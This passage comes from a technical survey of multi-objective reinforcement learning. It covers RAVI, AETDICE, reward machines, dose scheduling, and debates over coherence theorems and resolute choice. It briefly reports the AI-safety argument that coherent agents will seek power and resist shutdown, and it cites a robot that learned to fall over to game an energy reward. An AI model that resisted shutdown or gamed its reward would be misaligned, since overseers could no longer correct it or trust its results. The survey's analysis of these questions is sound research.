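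*Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) applies MOCAC's critic to a more practical problem, maintenance planning under ESR, and pairs it with an actor that can handle a very large number of actions. Peng, Pauwels and Baier, in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function* (2025), criticise both EUPG and MOCAC for noisy, inefficient learning and many settings to tune.

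### Reward-Aware Value Iteration

Peng, Tian and Fain keep the table but round the totals. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), requires a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state. It works backward through the recursion for V(s, c, n), the best expected utility from state s with accrued reward c and n steps left:

1. Scale the rewards so that each lies between 0 and 1, and choose a grid spacing α.
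2. For n = 0, set V to u(c) for every state and every grid point c.
3. For n = 1, consider each state, grid point and action. Add the discounted reward to c and round each entry down to a multiple of α.
4. Look up V for the new total in each possible next state, with one step fewer left, and average by probability.
5. Store the best action and its value, then repeat for n = 2 and so on up to T, the length of the episode.

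With α = 0.1, for example, a total of (2.37,0.58) becomes (2.3,0.5). Each rounding loses less than α on each objective. Over T steps and d objectives, the losses therefore add up to less than Tdα. Now suppose that u changes by less than ε whenever the totals change by less than δ altogether. Choosing α = δ/(Td) keeps the combined loss below δ. Peng and colleagues prove that with this spacing, up to constant factors, RAVI's policy comes within ε of the best possible ESR utility. The computing time grows in proportion to

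|S|² × |A| × (dT²/δ)ᵈ

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The time grows exponentially with the number of objectives but not with the length of the episode.

The proof assumes that the state and action determine the reward and that u is smooth enough for a suitable δ to exist. A utility function with a hard threshold has no such δ, because even a tiny rounding error can push a total across the threshold.

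The guarantee can require a much finer grid than a problem needs. For a problem with 50 steps, two objectives and the smaller total as u, the formula sets α to 0.001 to get within 0.1 of the best utility. This gives 50,000 levels per objective and 2.5 billion grid points per state. But if the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 4, scaling turns them into multiples of 0.25. Without discounting, a spacing of 0.25 then causes no rounding error, and the original 40,401 totals are enough.

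A grid that is too coarse can erase rewards. If the grid spacing α is 1 and the agent earns 0.4 at each step, RAVI rounds the accrued total down to zero after every step.

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI with α = 1 on a 100-step taxi problem on a 15 × 15 grid, where each objective is the service to one group of passengers. They compared it with linear weights, a Q-learning method that accounts for accrued reward, and two methods that serve each group in turn for a fixed time. The table includes only the better of the last two.

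| Groups | Utility function | RAVI | Q-learning with accrued reward | Fixed rotation | Linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | geometric mean | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 2 | smallest total | 3.00 | 0.39 | 4.07 | 0 |
| 3 | geometric mean | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 3 | smallest total | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 | 0 |
| 5 | geometric mean | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | smallest total | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

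RAVI usually won, and its lead grew with the number of groups, but fixed rotation beat it on the smallest total with two and three groups. An exact planner can't lose to a simple rotation, and another result in the paper suggests that better policies existed. When RAVI maximised a different fairness measure for two groups, a generalised mean with exponent −10, it scored 5.279. A return of (5,6) gives that score, and its smaller total is 5, whereas RAVI reached only 3 in the smallest-total test. Unless the layouts differed between the two tests, the rounding or the code must have lowered RAVI's result by two points. The paper does not discuss this.

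In a second problem, the agent gathers resources on a grid, and its utility drops steeply once enemies have done more than 2 units of damage. RAVI scored 3.40, and the best of the other methods scored 1.44. Both problems are deterministic, so these experiments do not test how RAVI handles chance. Peng and colleagues also prove that an agent can learn the model by exploring and then plan with RAVI, but they did not test this approach in experiments.

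### A reward that adds up to utility

EUPG has to practise in an environment, and RAVI needs a model of one. Kim, Suh and colleagues wanted to learn from recorded episodes alone. Many offline methods already exist, but they expect a single reward that they can add up. In *AETDICE*, they supply one by paying the agent the amount by which each step raises its utility:

new rewardₜ = u(cₜ + rₜ) − u(cₜ)

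Here cₜ is the reward accrued before step t. Since cₜ + rₜ is the accrued reward at the next step, the sum telescopes, which means that each term cancels part of the one before:

[u(c₁) − u(c₀)] + [u(c₂) − u(c₁)] + … + [u(G) − u(c_{T−1})] = u(G) − u(c₀)

To make the sum exactly u(G), Kim and colleagues set the first reward to u(r₀) and subtract nothing from it. In the two-round game, with the smaller total as u, the new rewards are:

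| Choices | Total return | First new reward | Second new reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then X | (8,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X, then Z | (7,3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| X, then Y | (4,4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Z, then Z | (6,6) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

After X, the new reward for Y is 4 instead of 0, because it takes account of the (4,0) that the agent already holds.

The expected sum of the new rewards is E[u(G)], the ESR criterion. Each new reward depends only on the augmented state and the transition that follows, so the Bellman equation holds again and any single-reward method works. This also prevents value function interference, because the agent averages utilities instead of return vectors.

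RAVI in effect gives the whole utility as a reward at the end of the episode. The step-by-step version gives the same total but earlier feedback, and it would also suit a policy-gradient method. Its rewards from step t onwards add up to u(G) − u(cₜ), so each action would get credit only for the utility gained after it. Because the action can't affect earlier rewards, subtracting u(cₜ) doesn't change the average gradient, and it should usually reduce the noise.

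The augmented state makes fixed data harder to learn from, because the recordings have to cover the relevant combinations of state, accrued reward and time, not just the relevant states. If a recorded taxi always served two groups equally, the data contain no examples of how to recover from an unequal start. Each further objective makes such gaps more likely.

### Adding an outer function

The same approach can be extended to SER. Kim and colleagues maximise

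g( E[u₁(G)], E[u₂(G)], … )

where each uᵢ scores a single episode and g combines the averages. If g simply adds them, this is ESR. If each uᵢ is just the total on one objective, g plays the part of the utility function under SER. When neither is linear, the designer can express a preference about individual episodes and another about the balance between averages.

The outer function g has to be concave, like the sum of the logarithms, which means that further gains add no more to g, and usually less, as an average rises. As in Space Traders, the effect of an action on g depends on what happens in other episodes, so the agent can't judge each state separately. Kim and colleagues optimise how often the policy reaches each augmented state and takes each action there. Each average is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and a concave function of weighted sums has only one peak or plateau, so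 the search can't get stuck between two policies as it did between ID and DI. The best policy may have to make random choices.

The algorithm, also called AETDICE, works from the recordings in three steps:

1. It estimates how much more or less often the new policy should take each recorded action than the data do, with a penalty for straying far from the data.
2. To compare actions, it gives each uᵢ a weight and adjusts the weights until they match the slopes of g at the new policy's averages.
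3. It trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, giving more importance to those that the new policy should take more often.

The weights contain the information about other episodes. If g is the sum of the logarithms and the averages are 10 and 40, the slopes are 1/10 and 1/40, so a gain on the objective with the lower average counts four times as much as an equal gain on the other. Under SER, these weights commit the agent to a trade-off, so it doesn't need the accrued reward. But the theory also requires g to be continuous, which rules out the jump at 88 per cent in Space Traders.

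### Results from recorded data

Kim and colleagues first used a taxi problem with two groups of passengers and 50-step episodes. The recorded data came from episodes that alternated between policies with different linear weights. The agent trained for ESR served both groups in every episode, while the one trained for SER served one group per episode and varied which one. When the taxi had served the first group three times by the middle of an episode, the ESR agent switched to the second group and the SER agent continued with the first.

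The next test used a maze with three goals, where the agent scores higher on each objective the closer it is to the corresponding goal. The scores use logarithms, so they can be negative.

| Method | ESR score | SER score |
|---|---|---|
| AETDICE, trained for ESR | 6.79 | 10.15 |
| AETDICE, trained for a compromise | 4.72 | 11.14 |
| AETDICE, trained for SER | −0.19 | 12.81 |
| Implicit Q-learning on augmented states | 7.20 | 10.17 |
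| Linear weights, best of three settings | −0.26 | 12.27 |

Implicit Q-learning, an existing offline method for a single reward, had the highest ESR score, which supports the argument that the new reward turns ESR into ordinary learning. The linear agents were weaker baselines than they should have been. An agent with equal linear weights should get the highest unweighted sum of the three totals, but no linear agent exceeded 203, and AETDICE reached 214 when trained for SER.

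The researchers also used the D4MORL recordings of simulated robots. For the ant, they chose utilities that rise ever faster with the distance covered in each of two directions, and a g that favours balance between the two averages. With AETDICE, the ant went in one direction in 67 per cent of episodes and in the other in 33 per cent. On the expert data, AETDICE scored 13.69, against 13.05 for the best linear agent and 13.04 for FairDICE, an offline method for SER.

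Choosing at random between simpler policies would have done just as well. Implicit Q-learning produced one agent for each direction, with average utilities of (1296,327) and (87,2393). Choosing between them with equal odds before each episode would average (692,1360), which scores 13.75. On the amateur data for the walking robot, the same method with two linear agents would score 14.64, while AETDICE scored 14.37. However, AETDICE finds a mixture by itself, so the designer doesn't have to train specialists and choose the odds.

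Another experiment rewarded the walking robot for efficiency, measured by comparing its speed with its energy use. When the utility function mainly emphasized saving energy, the robot often fell over, which ended the episode and stopped it using energy. Adding a second utility for staying upright largely prevented this and raised the efficiency score to 0.33, from 0.13 for the better of the two agents without it. Falling over was therefore not the best policy even by the original measure.

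### Remembering events instead of totals

When the reward depends on a sequence of events, the agent can use a much smaller memory. A reward machine has a few internal states that change when certain events happen. If a robot earns a reward for pressing button A once and then button B twice, the machine only has to record how much of that sequence the robot has completed.

In *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Aronis, Dastani and colleagues (2026) build one reward machine per objective and combine them, leaving out combinations of states that can never occur. Because the designer knows the machine's rules, the agent can also learn from what each real step would have produced in every other machine state. In one grid task with two buttons, Pareto Q-learning found only a couple of the undominated returns without these extra examples and all of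 them with the examples.

A reward machine does not always replace the accrued reward. It determines the reward for the next event but does not record how much the agent has already accrued. In some of these tasks, the robot can repeat one sequence any number of times before it completes the other. The machine returns to the same state after each repetition, so a policy that aims for exactly five repetitions has to keep its own count. Aronis and colleagues note that the machine's state is not generally enough for Pareto-optimal choices.

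### Daily, monthly and long-run doses

In the work-schedule problem from *It's a matter of timescale*, the choice of memory depends on the kind of harm. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues apply three measures of harm to the same doses. Acute harm depends on each day's dose and rises most steeply around 25 units. Medium-term harm depends on each person's actual total for the month and rises most steeply around 400. Long-run harm applies the same curve as medium-term harm to the average monthly total over many months. These measures correspond respectively to scoring each step separately, ESR and SER.

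The average daily doses, apart from small random effects, are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Only employee 1 can do task 1 without exceeding 25 units a day on average, so any rotation that protects her over the month exposes someone else to a high daily dose.

The monthly limit is also slightly out of reach for the group as a whole. Each dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) times a factor that depends on the person's skill (0.25, 0.4 or 0.8). Dividing each person's dose by their factor and adding the results always gives 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If all three had the same monthly total M, then

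M/0.25 + M/0.4 + M/0.8 = 7.75M = 3,150

so M would be about 406. No schedule can keep all three averages at or below 400.

Mertens and colleagues trained a separate agent for each measure and a fourth for the product of all three. The agent for daily harm mostly left people on the tasks that suited their skills. The ESR agent, trained with EUPG, rotated everyone and kept their totals near 400, though it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER agent protected employees 1 and 2 at the expense of employee 3, and the combined agent gave employee 3 the most toxic task even more often. The researchers conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, a need that the ESR results alone might not have shown.

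The difference between the ESR and SER schedules probably has more to do with the learning methods than with the timescales. Each person's utility lies between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the sum. Without the random effects, three equal totals of 406 give utilities of about 0.47 each, or 1.40 altogether. Giving employee 3 task 1 every day, with employee 1 on task 2 and employee 2 on task 3, produces totals of 1,680, 187.5 and 120, and the utilities add up to 1.98. A fixed schedule has the same value under ESR and SER when nothing is random, so the unfair schedule is better under both. EUPG, which produced a balanced schedule, therefore seems to have missed the optimum. Maximising the lowest utility instead of the sum would remove the incentive to sacrifice one person.

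Each kind of harm needs a different memory. For acute harm, the scheduler doesn't need to remember earlier doses. For harm over the month, it needs each person's total so far and the number of days left. If the designer adds the daily and monthly utilities together, the telescoping reward can handle both:

u_day(r) + u_month(c + r) − u_month(c)

When harm depends on an average over many months, the current month's record does not contain enough information, as in Space Traders. AETDICE's outer function could in principle supply what is missing, but the S-shaped harm curve is not concave, so the method's theory does not cover it.

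A real employer would probably care about the dose each person absorbs over the years, not an average. The scheduler would then need a second total for each person that doesn't reset at the end of the month. A limit on any 90 consecutive days would take even more memory, because the scheduler would have to keep each person's daily doses for that period to know when old doses drop out of the window.

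## Whether a committed agent is maximising a single number

An agent with either remedy makes consistent choices over a whole episode. Writers on AI safety have often argued that such an agent must, in effect, be maximising one utility function. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes this argument. The argument's premises are that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies. People who accept the conclusion often predict that such agents will seek power and resist shutdown.

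Under expected utility theory, an agent gives every outcome one number and ranks uncertain options by the average of that number. Two of the theory's axioms matter here:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a lottery between P and R to a lottery between Q and R with the same odds, whatever R is.

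An agent that optimises expected scalarised return (ESR) satisfies both the completeness and independence axioms. An agent that optimises scalarised expected return (SER) can violate independence, and an agent that leaves its objectives unranked violates completeness. An agent can violate either axiom and still avoid dominated results.

### One reward, but not over the original states

An ESR agent with a fixed u assigns each return a number and maximises the average of that number, as expected utility theory describes. Using the telescoping reward makes the agent an ordinary single-reward agent. But that reward depends on the accrued reward, and in general no reward defined on the original states can replace it.

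In the fairness problem, an agent that remembers the first reward gets a utility of 4 every time, while any agent that sees only the current state averages 2. For any single reward that depends only on the current state and action, at least one of the best policies ignores the past. So no such reward can rank the first agent's policy above all the policies without memory.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study criteria that depend on expected returns, as SER does. They prove that a single reward over current states and actions can rank all policies in the same order as such a criterion only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. A single reward of this kind therefore cannot represent a non-linear criterion unless that criterion happens to rank policies as a weighted sum would.

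An ordinary reward gives a mixture of two policies the average of their scores. In the two-round game, the smaller of the two expected totals is 0 for playing X twice and for playing Y twice, but 4 for tossing a coin to choose between these policies. An ordinary reward that scored the two policies equally would also give the mixture that same score.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four criteria, which are ranking objectives by strict priority, maximising the lowest objective, maximising the number of thresholds met, and maximising one objective once another reaches a threshold, as in Space Traders. A single reward can express these criteria only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

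These results require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to make the right one best. Skalse and Abate justify this by pointing out that training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones. Making the right policy best is almost trivial if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action.

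Even a plain sum of objectives can require memory. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
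|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same comparison and plays again, so it never works. Always playing is the worst of the four plans in the table by the agent's own valuation, but it is not Pareto-dominated, since no other plan contains as much play.

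Pitis proves that no reward over the original states can combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors and also meet three conditions. The first is that the combined preferences follow expected utility theory. The second is that the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The third is that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good on every objective. If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards meets all three conditions.

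The solution is another kind of augmented state, which stores one weight per objective and multiplies it by that objective's discount factor at each step. After one day, the weight is 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Playing again before starting work is then worth

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3) = 2.68

while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. The agent therefore keeps to its plan.

### When the best policy tosses a coin

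Under SER, the best policy may have to choose at random. In an example from *AETDICE*, the agent chooses once between three actions, which return (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9). Utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two totals, or the logarithm of their product.

| Policy | Average return | SER utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always (9,1) | (9,1) | log 9 |
| Always (4,4) | (4,4) | log 16 |
| Always (1,9) | (1,9) | log 9 |
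| Fair coin between (9,1) and (1,9) | (5,5) | log 25 |

The coin toss is best under SER. Under ESR it is worth only log 9, because every episode returns either (9,1) or (1,9). An ESR agent would therefore choose (4,4).

Suppose the SER agent's coin toss selects (9,1). If the agent applies u to the available options, (9,1) scores log 9 and (4,4) scores log 16, so it would rather switch to (4,4). It would also switch if the coin selected (1,9). An agent that always switches averages (4,4), which is dominated by the original plan's average of (5,5). If the agent could toss the coin again instead, a new toss would always look best, and it would never act.

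This preference breaks the independence axiom. The agent prefers (4,4) to (9,1). Combining each of them with an even chance of (1,9) gives:

- (9,1) or (1,9): average (5,5), utility log 25
- (4,4) or (1,9): average (2.5,6.5), utility log 16.25

The agent now prefers the lottery that contains (9,1), although the independence axiom requires it to prefer the one that contains (4,4). Therefore, no method of scoring individual returns and averaging the scores can reproduce its preferences. The agent still maximises a single number, u(E[G]), but that number is calculated for a whole policy and is not an average of scores for single episodes.

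### Resolute choice

Economists have studied the same conflict in people. Lotito reviews this work in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* and includes an example by Howard Raiffa. A person will draw a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. They receive a fixed prize if the ball is orange. If it is white, they choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise.

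Before the draw, the person has to say what they would choose if a white ball is drawn. If the prize for an orange ball is $1 million, people typically say they would take the certain million. If it is nothing, they typically prefer the gamble. But once a white ball is drawn, the orange prize is no longer possible, so the choice is the same in both cases. If people then consider only what is still possible, they will break one of the two plans.

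Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that people should consider only what is still possible. On this view, a person can let a past risk they have borne count in later choices. Lotito explains that such a person compares the complete lotteries again, including the branches that did not happen. In the coin example, keeping (9,1) then scores log 25 and switching to (4,4) scores log 16.25, so the agent prefers to keep (9,1). MOSS, one of the algorithms tested on Space Traders, makes a similar calculation when it counts trips that failed before reaching planet B.

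Edward McClennen's 1990 account of resolute choice leads to the same behaviour. Lotito contrasts three types of agent:

- A **myopic** agent makes the best plan but reconsiders at every step. It tosses the coin and then switches to (4,4).
- A **sophisticated** agent predicts that it would switch, so it rules out the coin toss and chooses (4,4) at the start.
- A **resolute** agent tosses the coin and accepts the result, because it lets its evaluation at the start settle its later choices.

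Only the resolute agent averages (5,5). Foresight alone does not help the sophisticated agent, because it plans around its future choices as if they were fixed. The policy-options agent in Space Traders was resolute, since it picked a whole policy before leaving planet A. The policy that AETDICE trains is resolute too, because training fixes the action probabilities and the agent does not recalculate them after seeing which action it drew.

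### Trading between unranked returns

An agent can also keep to a plan without ranking its objectives. Suppose it holds A = (6,6) and can trade A for B = (8,0), then B for A-minus = (5,5).

If the agent chooses by Pareto dominance at each step, both trades are permissible. Trading A for B improves the first objective and worsens the second, and trading B for A-minus does the opposite. But after both trades the agent holds A-minus (5,5), which is worse on both objectives than A (6,6), where it started.

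The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the biblical story of Abraham in the same way. Refusing to set out for the mountain is better than turning back at its foot, but Abraham may be unable to rank either way of saving his son Isaac against obeying God by sacrificing him. He could therefore set out, turn back, and end up worse off than if he had stayed at home, although each decision made sense when he made it.

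Tracking accrued reward does not by itself prevent the loss. If the agent counts its initial holding as accrued reward, the first trade adds (2,−6) and the second adds (−3,5). After the first trade its tally is (8,0), and it can choose to finish with (8,0) or (5,5), neither of which dominates the other. An agent that received (8,0) by chance at the same moment would have the same augmented state, and it could accept (5,5) without having passed up anything better. The tally doesn't distinguish the two agents because it omits the options each has turned down.

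An agent with a fixed target will not complete the sequence of trades if its target is undominated. An agent aiming for (6,6) refuses the first trade, and one aiming for (8,0) accepts the first but refuses the second. But an agent aiming for (5,5) would make both trades, because together they yield (5,5). Commitment to a target therefore protects the agent only if whoever chose the target knew what was achievable.

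Thornley proposes a rule that needs no target. If the agent has turned down an option, it must not settle for anything it likes less than that option. After trading (6,6) for (8,0), for example, the agent must refuse (5,5). It can finish with either (6,6) or (8,0) without deciding which is better. Thornley uses this agent as a counterexample to the first premise of the coherence argument, because it violates completeness and still avoids the dominated strategy.

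In the two-round game, the rule has to cover totals that the agent gave up but never received. Choosing X first gives up (6,6), so the agent must not choose Y next and finish with (4,4). It can still choose X or Z. To apply the rule, the agent needs to know which totals were reachable before its first choice, as well as what it has received since.

Sometimes the agent also has to look ahead. Suppose it holds (6,6) and is offered the trade for (8,0), but this time accepting would let it then trade (8,0) for (7,7). If it refuses the first trade, it keeps (6,6) and misses (7,7). Remembering the offers it turned down would not prevent this, because it was never directly offered (7,7). Before the first trade, it has to compare whole sequences of trades and discard any whose result is dominated by the result of another. Sami Petersen developed a formal rule of this kind in 2023.

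When outcomes depend on chance, the agent has to compare plans instead of final results. Suppose it turns down a guaranteed (5,5) for a gamble, loses, and can now choose only between (1,0) and (0,1). Applying the rule to results would forbid both, although taking the gamble may have been reasonable. If the rule applies to plans, the agent can carry out the undominated plan it was following when it gambled.

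### Why keep to a plan after the coin has landed?

Resolute choice seems to require the agent to do something it no longer wants to do. After the coin selects (9,1), the agent can get (4,4) instead, and its utility function scores (4,4) higher.

For an agent that repeats the task many times, this objection involves a miscalculation. Suppose it has 1,000 episodes, half returning (9,1) and half returning (1,9). The totals are (5000,5000). Replacing one (9,1) with (4,4) changes them to (4995,5003), and the product of the two averages falls from 25 to about 24.99. Switching looks better only if the agent applies u to the current episode alone, which is a mistake under SER because SER is meant for users who care about the whole series.

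If the agent acts only once, nobody receives the average of (5,5), so keeping to the plan needs another justification. Bradley and Stefánsson offer one based on fairness in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. They argue that when a coin toss decides which of two people receives an indivisible good, having a fair chance can benefit even the person who loses. Ignoring the result would take this benefit away.

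Their argument also explains why the person tossing the coin should not toss it again. If heads means that the first person wins, and heads always leads to a second toss, the second person's overall chance rises to

½ + ½ × ½ = ¾

and the first person's falls to one quarter. The second toss looks fair on its own but makes the whole procedure unfair.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend resoluteness only in some cases. They also consider people who prefer bets with known odds. Such a person may plan to take a particular bet and then learn something that makes its odds uncertain. Keeping to the plan would then mean ignoring a relevant change without protecting any lasting benefit.

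A similar limit applies to the SER agent. If a user values each objective's chances, as they may when the objectives stand for different people, the agent has a reason to respect a single toss. If the user cares only about the return of that one episode, ESR is the right criterion and (4,4) was the better choice from the start.

### Who picks the target?

A committed agent gives great power to whoever chose its plan. Pitis discusses this as "first period dictatorship", where the preferences held at the start determine everything that follows. That may be acceptable for a short delivery trip, but not for a system that serves several generations, or a person whose preferences change.

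One of Pitis's compromises lets the agent's early preferences fade. At every step, the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward with its current preferences, and η controls how much of the old weights it keeps. In one test, the agent starts with the original preference for play and gradually comes to prefer playing only occasionally.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
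|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.00 | Plays for 5 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 2.635 |

With η at 0.95, the first decision-maker loses only about 1 per cent of the best possible value, and later preferences still take effect. The loss is small because discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless to them. In a short episode without discounting, later steps matter as much as early ones, so the first decision-maker would lose more from this compromise.

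Return-conditioned agents also need a way to choose between undominated targets. Pareto dominance rules out (5,5) when (6,6) is available, but it doesn't rank (6,6) against (8,0). A user can choose the target, or the agent can pick one at random. Either method avoids a dominated result as long as the agent keeps to the target. If a designer instead writes a rule that always selects the target with the highest score, that score is a utility function, and the agent no longer leaves its objectives unranked.

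### Can an observer redescribe the agent as a maximiser?

Someone who defends the coherence argument could reply that a target is just a utility function in another form. Vamplew and colleagues suggest such a function for single-objective agents that should stop once they have enough. If ω is the desired amount and G the return, it is

u(G) = −|ω − G|

With several objectives, utility can be defined as minus the sum of the gaps between the target and the achieved return. A return-conditioned agent that always hits its target then gets the maximum utility of 0. When nothing is random, the agent can legitimately be described as maximising this function, although the function is unusual. With a target of (5,5), it ranks (5,5) above (6,6), so it lacks the monotonicity that kept earlier utility functions from favouring dominated returns.

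When outcomes are random, a return-conditioned policy can act differently from an agent that minimises its average distance from the target. In the earlier example, the choice is between a certain (5,5) and a one-in-ten chance of (9,9). If the target is (9,9), the safe action misses by 4 + 4 = 8, while the gamble misses by 18 nine times in ten, or 16.2 on average. An agent that minimised the average distance would take the safe action, but the return-conditioned policy always gambles.

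An observer could instead suppose that the agent maximises its chance of hitting the target exactly. That fits the gamble but not the example by Paster and colleagues. In their example, the trained policy takes a risky action in a third of episodes, and that action hits the target only half the time. The policy therefore hits the target in five sixths of episodes, although the safe action would hit it every time. The policy reproduces how often each action preceded the target in the data, which neither utility function explains.

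A more general redescription assigns a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. It works for any deterministic policy, as long as the state includes everything the policy responds to, including one that plays X and then Y in the two-round game and finishes with a dominated total. Because the redescription fits coherent and incoherent agents equally well, it can't support the claim that coherence leads to maximisation.

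The SER agent in the coin example also maximises an ordinary reward, the plain sum of the two objectives. Under that reward, (9,1) and (1,9) both score 10 and (4,4) scores 8, so tossing a coin between the first two is among the best policies. But always choosing (9,1) is equally good, as is any other mixture of (9,1) and (1,9). Maximising the sum therefore doesn't account for the agent's even odds, which give it the highest SER utility.

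Bradley and Stefánsson consider redescribing the outcomes instead. Receiving a good after a fair toss could count as a different outcome from receiving it because someone decided so. If the outcomes include the chances, a preference for tossing the coin no longer conflicts with the standard axioms, at least formally. But the same method could be used to excuse many other violations, so the axioms would rule out much less behaviour.

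An observer can test whether the agent with unranked objectives is maximising a single utility function by offering it pairs of options. Between (6,6) and (8,0), the agent sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, which a single utility function could explain if both had the same score. The observer then replaces (6,6) with (6.5,6.5), which the agent always prefers to (6,6). If the original scores were equal, the agent should now always take (6.5,6.5) over (8,0). But (6.5,6.5) does not dominate (8,0) either, so the agent still sometimes takes (8,0). No single utility function can explain all these choices, because (8,0) would need the same score as both (6,6) and (6.5,6.5).

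An observer can still describe the agent as maximising a single number by giving it a new utility function each time its target changes. But the observer then has to know the target to predict the agent's next choice, and no fixed utility function of the agent's determines that target.
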